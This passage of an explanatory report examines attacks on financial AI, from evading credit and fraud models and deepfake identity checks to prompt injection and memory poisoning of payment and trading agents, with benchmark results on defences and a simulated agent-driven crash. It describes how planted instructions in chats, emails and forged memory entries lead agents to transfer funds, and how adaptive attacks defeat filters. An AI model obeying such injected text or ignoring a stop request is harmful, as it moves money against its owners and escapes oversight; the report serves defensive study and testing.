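The experiment shows that the models are fragile, but not that criminals can exploit this. The attack shifted 28 of the features by the same amount, and these were anonymised mixtures of the original data. Fraudsters don't set such values directly, and there may be no real payment that would produce the shifted ones.

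The limits were more realistic in a test on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, changed only features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, card balances and the loan's purpose. They also tested adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. Altered examples made up a fifth of the data here. The table gives the share of defaults that their transformer model caught. (Transformers are the design behind language models, adapted here to tables.)

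| Test data | Ordinary training | Trained on fixed-size changes | Trained on a mix of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 68.4% | 75.0% |
| Fixed-size changes | 65.6% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Small changes aimed at the threshold | 50.5% | 64.6% | 75.6% |
| Random extreme values | 73.9% | 66.4% | 72.8% |

The figures of 94 and 95 percent are misleading because a model that catches more defaulters after they alter their data has probably learned to recognise the alteration. Niewzwaag and colleagues give a similar explanation, since this attack moved features by a fixed amount, whereas real applicants would lie by different amounts.

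The changes aimed at the threshold are a better test. Training on a mix of attacks raised the share of defaults caught under these changes from 50.5 to 75.6 percent, almost as high as on unaltered data. Training only on fixed-size changes helped less, and it made the model more likely to approve loans in general, so it missed more defaults among unaltered applications.

Money launderers can also change where their payments go. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. They used realistic but artificial data from IBM and a model that searches networks of accounts for illicit transfers. The attacker could redirect illicit transfers only to other criminal accounts, and couldn't change the sender, amount or date.

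When the attacker redirected half of these transfers, a standard measure of how well the model ranks illicit transfers above lawful ones fell by up to a fifth. It fell by less than 5 percent when the attacker redirected at most 5 percent of them. Redirecting transfers at random did much less harm. After adversarial training, the targeted attack did only about as much harm as random redirection had done before, and performance without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

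Heijmans and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the whole model and every transaction. No real launderer knows that much, but real launderers can also change amounts and dates.

Buying a newer model may not improve protection against crafted inputs. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that recent general-purpose models for tabular data were usually easier to evade than the best conventional ones.

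### Synthetic faces, voices and documents

Credit and fraud models rely on the bank knowing who the customer is. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. Banks often check new customers online by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document, but a forger can put the same invented face in both. Zeng and colleagues describe a method for producing any number of consistent photographs of a single face.

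In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, issued an alert saying that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or forged identity documents. Some of the increase may come from banks looking harder. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five fraud attempts against biometric checks, such as face recognition. Entrust sells identity checks, and its figures can include only detected attempts.

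A presentation attack is one of two ways to get a false face past an online check. The camera works properly but films something false. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* explains that the fraudster may wear a mask or hold up a screen showing a deepfake. The picture may then contain clues such as glare, a flat surface or the edge of the screen.

In an injection attack (unrelated to prompt injection), software replaces the camera's video with a fake before the bank's detector receives it. The detector has no screen or mask to find, and a good deepfake may contain no visible flaw. Entrust says these attacks rose by 40 percent in a year.

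Many banks ask the customer to blink or turn their head, but face-swapping software can now copy these movements. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 study of commercial checking services, which often gave more weight to whether the person made the right movement than to where the video came from. According to Digital Watch's *Why detecting deepfakes is no longer enough to stay secure*, companies need to check the device and the whole session as well as the face. For example, the bank's app can look for software that imitates a camera, and can give random instructions with a short time limit. These checks will also reject some honest customers, such as people with old phones, slow connections or disabilities.

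People are poor at spotting AI-generated voices. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, cites a 2025 study in which participants correctly identified them only about 60 percent of the time. A bank that receives a large payment request by phone should therefore call the customer back on a number it already has, however familiar the caller sounds.

The best protection against forged documents is evidence that the applicant didn't supply. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, suggests confirming identity with independent sources, according to Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*. A bank could read the signed data on a passport's chip or ask the authority that issued the document. These checks expose invented people, but not a real person who lets a criminal use their name.

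### Defences and what they cost

Checking facts at their source is the strongest defence for credit too. If the employer or tax office confirms an income of $42,000, the applicant gains nothing by claiming $60,000. The check takes time and may cost money, and it works poorly for people who are self-employed or paid in cash. A lender can save time and money by checking only the figures that decide the outcome. In the example, the applicant who claims $60,000 passes with exactly 550 points and would fail with any lower income, so the lender should verify that income. Someone with 640 points would pass even if they had exaggerated their income by $90,000.

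The lender can also rely less on features that are easy to change. Suppose it cuts the weight of stated income from one point to half a point per $1,000, and gives everyone 21 extra points to compensate. The applicant still scores 532, but now has to invent $36,000 of income instead of $18,000 to pass. However, the change also lowers the scores of honest people with good incomes. Someone who really earns $80,000 loses 19 points.

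Online quotes let applicants test a lender's income threshold by trying different incomes. If the lowest income that passes could be any of 64 values, $1,000 apart, someone who halves the range with each attempt finds it in six attempts. After three attempts, eight values remain. A limit of three quotes therefore forces a cautious liar to exaggerate more than necessary, which makes the lie easier to notice. But it also inconveniences honest people comparing loans, and attackers are getting more efficient. Zeng and colleagues describe a method by Pandey and colleagues that needs about 75 percent fewer attempts because it changes only the most useful features.

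These limits fail if one person can apply under many names, so lenders also look for links between accounts, such as a shared phone, address or bank account. FinCEN's warning signs include apparently coordinated activity among similar accounts and rapid transactions from new accounts, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). Families and student housemates also share addresses, so a link should prompt a closer look rather than automatic refusal.

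A second model adds more protection if it uses different information from the first. The two models in Fok and colleagues' experiment failed on nearly the same payments because they were trained on the same data. Instead, one model could score the application form while another scores the applicant's bank transactions. But the two scores will conflict more often for honest applicants, and someone has to resolve those cases.

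Adversarial training doesn't slow down applicants, but the developer has to guess what attackers will do and retrain the model as their methods change. It also can't expose a false salary if the amount is ordinary and every other figure on the form is consistent with it, because the application is then identical to an honest one.

A person can review applications that score just above the threshold, where careful liars are likely to be. If a lender normally gets about 300 applications with scores from 540 to 549 and 300 from 550 to 559, but one month gets 250 and 450, it should find out why. Some of the extra 150 in the higher band may be honest people who paid off debt on good advice. Attackers who know about the review can aim for 570, but in the example they would have to invent another $20,000 of income.

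### Explaining a refusal without revealing how to pass

Many lenders have to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. This is fair and helps people improve their finances, but it also tells dishonest applicants which figures to change. A lender that explained its whole scoring formula would make the manipulation in the example above very easy.

The danger of explaining a credit denial depends on which feature the explanation names. Telling applicants that their income is too low helps them cheat only if the lender doesn't verify income. Telling them that they are using too much of their card limit may lead them to raise the limit instead of paying off debt, but that is a flaw in the feature, and secrecy would only hide it. A lender can therefore be quite precise about anything that is hard to fake and actually lowers the risk. For example, it could tell an applicant that paying $1,800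 off the card would be enough, but give only a general reason when the decision depends on figures it can't check.

Banks have better reason to keep their fraud and money-laundering checks secret. If launderers learn the amount that triggers an alert, they can split their payments to stay below it, a practice known as smurfing. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) looked for signs of this in real bank data and found none, though according to the paper this can't prove that the bank's controls work. But secrecy alone is a weak defence, because an attacker can practise on a substitute model or learn from refusals.

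When a payment or identity check fails, the bank can offer everyone it refuses another way to prove who they are, such as taking their passport to a branch. Honest customers usually need this rather than an explanation of which rule caused the failure. The offer reveals nothing about the bank's model, and a fraudster with an invented face is unlikely to accept it.

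## Limiting what an agent can do with money and records

A credit or fraud model only produces a score, which other software or a person uses. An agent can act on its own output, so an attacker who misleads the agent may not need to break into anything else. No filter catches every attack, so the controls around an agent have to limit the harm it can do after an attack succeeds.

### When an error becomes an act

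A wrong payment is much harder to correct than a wrong summary, which a judge can check by reading the brief. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it acts before the recipient withdraws the money. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. After a bad share trade, the owner can usually only trade back at the new price. Edits to records seem easier to undo if the system keeps the old version, but someone may already have acted on the false entry, for example by seizing a car over a debt that the owner had paid.

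*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that buy, sell and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent only gives advice. At level 1, it carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it acts freely within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. At level 3, people set only the goals and constraints. Nobody approves individual transactions at the top two levels, so software has to enforce any limit on a single payment.

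The review also describes 12 ways in which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another. For example, a prompt injection may lead an agent to sign a transfer, which the payment network then accepts because the signature is genuine. Mao and colleagues mark some of the 12 as speculative because few incidents or experiments support them.

### Attacks through tools, messages and memory

An agent's tools, such as a web search or a payment service, bring in untrusted text and carry out the resulting action. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined the published code of seven trading agents. Two of them, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it. A planted headline could therefore lead the model to write and run a program that serves the attacker. The researchers found this weakness by reading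 the code and did not try to exploit it.

Under x402, a payment standard started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a website can respond to an agent's request by demanding payment, and the agent can pay without asking anyone. Because the website supplies the payment instructions, the agent may pay a dishonest seller as readily as an honest one unless ordinary software checks the price and the recipient.

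Agents also receive messages from other agents. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, one agent hires another, and the payment stays in escrow until a third agent, the evaluator, judges the work. An attacker who controls the evaluator could release the money for work that nobody did. Paying without escrow is no safer, yet Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had paid each other over $3 million without escrow or verification.

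A malicious message can spread if each agent that obeys it also passes it on. The expected number of new infections from one agent is the number of agents that read its messages times the chance that each reader obeys and repeats the message. In the LivePI benchmark, prompt injections succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model tested. At that rate, an agent with ten readers would cause an average of 1.07 new infections, just enough for the message to keep spreading. With 20 readers, Wang and Saxena calculate an 85 percent chance that one infected agent starts a lasting outbreak. These estimates are probably too high, because an agent can obey a message without repeating it. But under the same formula, halving the number of readers reduces the expected spread by as much as halving the rate at which injections succeed.

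Stored memory allows an attack to take effect long after the agent reads the false data. Suppose an agent reads a forged email and saves a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Weeks later, it pays the supplier's next genuine invoice into the attacker's account, and nothing in that invoice looks wrong.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on cryptocurrency agents. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, false memories planted in a widely used agent framework led to unauthorised transfers. These attacks succeeded more often than prompt injections, and defences against prompt injection did little once the stored context was corrupt. This is plausible, since the model receives an agent's own notes as trusted background. The trading agents have similar weaknesses. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, keeps a log of past decisions and separates the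 entries with a marker that the model can also write. An attacker could therefore use injected text to forge a past decision that includes a false lesson for future trades.

### Two large losses

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a fake company, and after several interviews they persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware.

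On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then began taking bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

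In the Binance theft, AI helped the attackers get in, but a script using stolen credentials moved the money. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that a model chose the transfers or was misled by false data. An internal AI tool shouldn't help someone on one employee's computer take over a colleague's system, and a cap on hourly withdrawals that the developers' credentials couldn't change might have made the theft much smaller. Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

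The second loss occurred on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a disused function on one server. No language model or attacker was involved. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls had failed to stop the orders before they reached the market. A faulty agent with access to a broker could also send a flood of unintended orders and cause large losses.

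Neither case shows an attacker using false data to make an agent move money. The evidence for that still comes from experiments.

### What published trading agents leave out

Wang and Saxena developed FARSIGHT, a framework for rating trading agents. They started with 127 papers, kept the 15 that described a complete trading agent in enough detail, and rated each agent against a fixed list of controls.

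None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and TradingAgents takes more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. None combines a record of where news came from with a requirement for a second source.

None of the seven designs with published code has a mechanism outside the model to enforce a stop-loss (a rule that sells once a loss reaches a set level) or a limit on the size of a holding. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that monitors risk, but its code contains neither.

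These findings are weak evidence about commercial products. A running system may have controls that its paper leaves out, and a broker may impose its own limits. The seven code releases unsurprisingly lack trading limits, since they are research prototypes that can't place real orders. The danger arises when someone connects one to a brokerage account without adding limits.

### One headline in a simulated market

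To estimate the cost of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares and asked each for 324 decisions. Half the cases included one unsourced headline saying the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77 percent of those cases and the other two sold in all of them, nearly always the whole holding.

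The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just dropped 6 percent and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money.

The researchers then built a market in which hundreds of simulated agents traded with the same frequencies. It rests on these assumptions:

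- There is one share, with a true value that stays at $100 for the whole hour.
- Other traders buy when the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference.
- Each sale moves the price more when the market is already volatile.
- Each agent holds 300 shares, decides every four minutes and sells everything in one order.
- The fake headline reaches about 93 percent of the agents.

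The headline lowered the price by only 0.1 percent in a market without agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in 2 percent of runs, and with 200 agents, in 92 percent. With 300 or more, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed.

The speed of a sale affects the price more than the number of shares sold. A seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and other traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 below value. In the simulation, the price fell by close to that, 2.6 percent. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares, but those that receive the headline sell about 112,000 of them within four minutes, or 467 a second. Even if their orders arrived evenly, the price would have to fall by about $5.80 to attract enough buyers. The average simulated fall was larger, at 9.6 percent,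 probably because the orders arrived in bunches.

Agents can also worsen a crash that they didn't start. In a simulation, a large sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent, about as much as the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3 percent because the agents sold as the price dropped. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was 10.8 percent, and Luna agents made no difference.

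### Why the exchange pause failed and outside limits worked

US exchanges pause trading when prices move suddenly. In the simulated version of this rule, the price can't go more than 5 percent above or below its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. If the average has dropped to $96, for example, the lower limit is $91.20, so a price of $92 doesn't start the pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause started about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall.

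Wang and Saxena then tested controls outside the model. An automatic halt blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent of a full holding. A third control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

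| Control | Fake headline | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three outside controls | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The halt works because the first sharp fall triggers it, which blocks the orders that haven't arrived yet. Hard limits are less effective against the headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6 percent of those runs still crashed. Requiring a second source doesn't help in the 2010-sized crash because the agents are reacting to prices instead of news.

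A loss limit should stop an agent from trading rather than sell its shares. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each wave of forced sales triggered the next.

Automatic halts also cause false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

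The number of agents needed for a crash is the least reliable result. Real agents don't all decide at the same interval. When the intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 did in 97 percent. A market five times deeper crashed every time with 1,500 agents. That is about 1 percent of the agent-run accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and react in the same way. The simulated agents also couldn't search for other reports before selling. The case for halts and hard limits is stronger, because they kept working when the researchers varied the market, the agents' speed and the mix of models.

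### Permissions and untrusted text

The first control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that researches shares needs to read prices but not to place orders, and one that summarises court documents doesn't need to write to the case register. Each agent should have its own credentials, so the operator can cancel one agent's access without stopping the rest. Least privilege can't protect an agent whose job is to make payments, because that agent needs the permission an attacker wants.

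The operator should separate untrusted text from the part of the system that chooses actions. When an invoice arrives, a model with no tools can read it and return only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software then looks up the supplier's bank account, compares the amount with the purchase order, and passes only these checked values to the part that can pay. A hidden instruction in the invoice might still change the amount, but it can't add a new recipient. The separation is less useful when the task depends on free text, as in trading on news, because a false claim can pass through as an ordinary value.

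### Spending and position limits

In the trading simulation described earlier, a false report led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 to one order. Capping each order at 10 percent of the agent's funds would have limited that order to $2,000. If the share then lost 30 percent of its value, the client would lose $600 instead of about $4,800.

But eight such orders add up to the original $16,000. A daily cap of 20 percent blocks everything after the second order, so the agent commits at most $4,000 and the client loses $1,200. The cap should count every purchase, even if the agent sells the shares the same day, because repeated buying and selling also loses money.

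An attacker who returns every day could still use up the account in five days, so the client also needs a limit on the total holding in any one share. Someone should investigate whenever the agent reaches a limit. All the limits have to be hard limits, calculated from the broker's records.

Dollar limits can miss the real risk of a trade. An agent might sell a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the buyer wishes, and buy another that lets it sell them at $95. If it receives $100 for the pair, it can lose at most $400. Without the second option, it can lose almost $9,900 if the share becomes worthless. An attacker only needs to persuade the agent that the second option is a waste of money. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that software calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before the order goes out.

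### Approvals, delays and memory

A second person should approve actions that are large, unusual or hard to reverse, although approval is too slow for most trades. The approval screen should show the recipient and amount from the payment system, because the agent's summary may repeat an attacker's false information.

Delaying an agent's actions gives people time to find errors, but it helps only if someone uses that time to check. A bank might hold an agent's first payment to any new account for 24 hours while an employee calls the recipient on a known number. A court could save an agent's changes as drafts until a clerk releases them. Delays suit payments and records better than trading, where the price moves in the meantime.

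An agent's memory needs similar controls. Each note should include its source and date, and notes based on outside text should stay in quarantine until someone verifies them. Some facts, such as a supplier's bank account, should never come from memory. The system should also record which notes, rulings and headlines the agent used for each decision.

### The stop switch

A stop switch removes an agent's authority to act. It should cancel the agent's credentials at the bank or broker, along with any open orders, because the model may not follow a request to stop, including one from another agent.

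Someone also needs permission to use the switch, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that they must have it before an incident. Otherwise an employee who notices a problem on a Saturday may spend an hour looking for a manager willing to halt a profitable system. Even with permission, a person is too slow to stop the fastest losses, as the first four minutes of the Binance theft show, so ordinary software should trigger the switch when losses, payments or the number of orders pass a set level.

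Stopping an agent can also do harm, since it may leave a two-part trade half completed or delay wages due that day. Operators should decide in advance who will finish such tasks by hand.

### How far firms have adopted these controls

The survey behind the widely repeated claim that 72 percent of US banks lack stop switches or procedures for reporting AI failures doesn't support it. The figure appears in the headline of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, and Wang and Saxena repeat it.

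In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals chose which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38 percent chose reporting failures to regulators, 34 percent chose stop switches, and the rest chose compensating customers or preparing for adversarial attacks. These figures don't measure how many banks lack each control, because a bank with an adequate stop switch could still rank it last and a bank with no controls could give only one answer. The company's press release nevertheless describes the 34 percent as saying that stop switches "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer (2026)). The survey does suggest that many bankers consider regulatory reporting and stop switches weak, though Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks and benefits from that finding.

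Some products leave customers to set their own limits. In August 2026, two months before the theft, Binance launched Agent OS, a service that lets AI agents trade on users' accounts. It has no built-in loss limits and relies on those that users set on their subaccounts, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). Such limits can work well if the exchange enforces them, but the customers who need them most may be less likely than others to set them.

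US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. These controls already apply to conventional trading software, and they work equally well when a language model places the orders.

Central banks worry more about many agents acting together. According to Wang and Saxena, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in a June 2026 speech that autonomous agents could set off a market collapse. A broker can reduce that risk by halting its own customers' agents, but agents at other firms may still be selling.

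## Testing the defences, human reviewers included

Filters, limits and second approvers can all seem well designed and still fail in use. A bank or court can find out which ones work by attacking its own system before someone else does. But an easy test makes a weak defence look strong, and many published defences have passed easy tests.

### Testing the whole system

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) planted malicious instructions where an agent called OpenClaw would read them. The agent ran on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Instructions posted in a group chat worked every time with all five models tested. Testing the models alone would have missed at least part of the cause, which was that OpenClaw's software gave messages from anyone in the group the same "user" label as its owner's requests.

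A lender could test its whole system, from text extraction to payment, like this:

1. Define the harm as a wrong decision or action, such as approving a loan that the lender's policy would refuse.
2. Decide what the attacker can reach and what they know. A borrower can upload documents and see the final answer, while an employee may also know how the filters work.
3. Choose files that the system refuses, and make a copy of each that differs only in the manipulated item.
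4. Run both versions through everything, including the hard limits and the staff who review the output.
5. Compare the decisions.

The test uses refused files because an attack can't cause an approval that the lender would have given anyway. The lender should also run the clean files twice, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the system approves 30 of 200 attacked copies, but approves 8 of the 200 clean files on the second run. The attack then accounts for about 22 approvals, or 11 percent of the files. A third version of each file, with harmless hidden text of the same length, would show whether the instruction or the odd formatting caused the change.

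Published benchmarks (standard tests) define harm in different ways, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues check whether the harm happened, for example by looking for a transfer in the wallet's records. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent requests the harmful action, even if another control would have stopped it.

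MetaPI also excludes anything that a document's author is entitled to decide. A supplier may set the amount on its own bill, so an inflated bill doesn't count as an attack. This is a sensible way to isolate prompt injection, but the bank still loses money on the inflated bill. The bank's own test therefore also needs to include forged payslips, altered rulings and false news, especially since false news changed far more trading decisions than prompt injections did.

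### What a defence costs

An attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate and a measure of how much ordinary work the system still completes, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

Wang and colleagues built MetaPI by adding attacks to three existing tests of agents' ordinary abilities. They produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks and tried eight defences. A second model wrote each attack and revised it up to 12 times in response to the results. The table shows results for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash in AppWorld, a test made up of everyday jobs in simulated apps. It leaves out one defence that ran on a different model.

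| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeed | Score on ordinary tasks | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | 41.7% | 77.1% | 1.04× |
| PromptArmor | Has a model find and remove injected text | 35.4% | 78.0% | 1.19× |
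| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67× |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent with rules that it updates during the task | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before the agent reads outside text | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent then did less than half as well at its ordinary work. Problems in delivering the attacks may have made CaMeL look more effective than it is. Spotlighting halved the attacks' success rate here with little downside, but on a set of command-line tasks it lowered the rate only from 44.4 to 37.8 percent. The percentages in the table fit a total of 48 attacks, so small differences mean little, such as the two attacks that separate spotlighting from sandwiching.

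Many older benchmarks don't measure this drawback. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent in most of them can decide what to do from the user's first request alone. A defence that makes the agent ignore outside text doesn't lower its score on such a test, but a lender's agent has to act on what a bank statement contains.

A defence's interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per task. Zhao and colleagues built a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call against fixed rules. It stopped all the LivePI attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tried it with. In ordinary work it sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked 1, an interruption rate of 1 percent. But the 899 calls came from 123 tasks, so it may have interrupted as many as 9 tasks, or 7 percent. The researchers wrote some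 of the rules to fit the attacks in their own test, and they warn that a system with more rules may interrupt more often.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose a bank tests its system with 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0099, so the bank can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

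An attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound applies only to attacks like those the bank tried. Three hundred rewordings of one hidden instruction mostly test the defence against that instruction. Of the 169 LivePI cases, 150 combine ten templates with five goals and three kinds of document. If all 169 were independent, the defence's perfect result would give an upper bound of 1.8 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger because so many cases share templates.

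Repeated attacks on the same target aren't independent. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, so a test needs many different cases as well as many attempts at each.

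Confirming a low false-positive rate takes even more testing. In the earlier example of a court's detector, half of the flags would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.01 percent. To confirm a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, the court would have to run about 30,000 clean filings through the detector without one false alarm. Courts have plenty of old filings, but someone has to check that they are clean.

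### Attackers who have studied the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after learning how the defence works, usually by revising the attack after each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users seeking forbidden answers. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

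Attacks from a fixed set had success rates as low as 1 percent against two defences, spotlighting and sandwiching. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three failed over 90 percent of the time and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. The defence MELON failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who didn't know its design, and 95 percent against one who did.

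The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Together, the competitors succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. An organisation that tests only with software can therefore miss attacks that people would find.

In the MetaPI table, by contrast, spotlighting failed only 25 percent of the time. The models and tasks differed, and so did the attackers' effort. Wang and colleagues allowed 12 revisions per attack, while Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether anyone could break the defence at all. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how hard the attacker tried.

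A litigant can't send a court thousands of versions of a brief and watch how each summary changes, so the 95 percent figures probably overstate the risk from a typical filing. But a litigant can practise on a similar model at home. The study gives good reason to distrust filters and special prompts, but it doesn't show that spending caps fail, because none of the 12 defences was a hard limit on what an agent can do.

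### Results for recent models

LivePI's attacks tried to make the agent send out private data, switch off security settings, run an attacker's code or transfer cryptocurrency. The success rates varied widely with where the instructions appeared:

| Where the instructions appeared | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
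| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to public code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 came through group chat. Without the group-chat cases, the attack success rate would be 1.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. The document row is the relevant one for a court whose summariser reads only uploaded documents. Even there, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent.

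Newer models have improved unevenly. Claude Opus 5 resisted all 129 browser attack scenarios in Anthropic's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the previous version. But in AppWorld, which uses different tasks and attacks, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 all succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. A bank can't tell from any of these figures how a model will behave with the bank's own documents and tools.

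### How often people catch wrong AI advice

No good published figure seems to exist for how often judges, lawyers or loan officers catch AI advice that someone has deliberately made wrong. Judges do miss some mistakes. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and other errors.

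Experiments with wrong advice have mostly used other groups. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 percent further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person.

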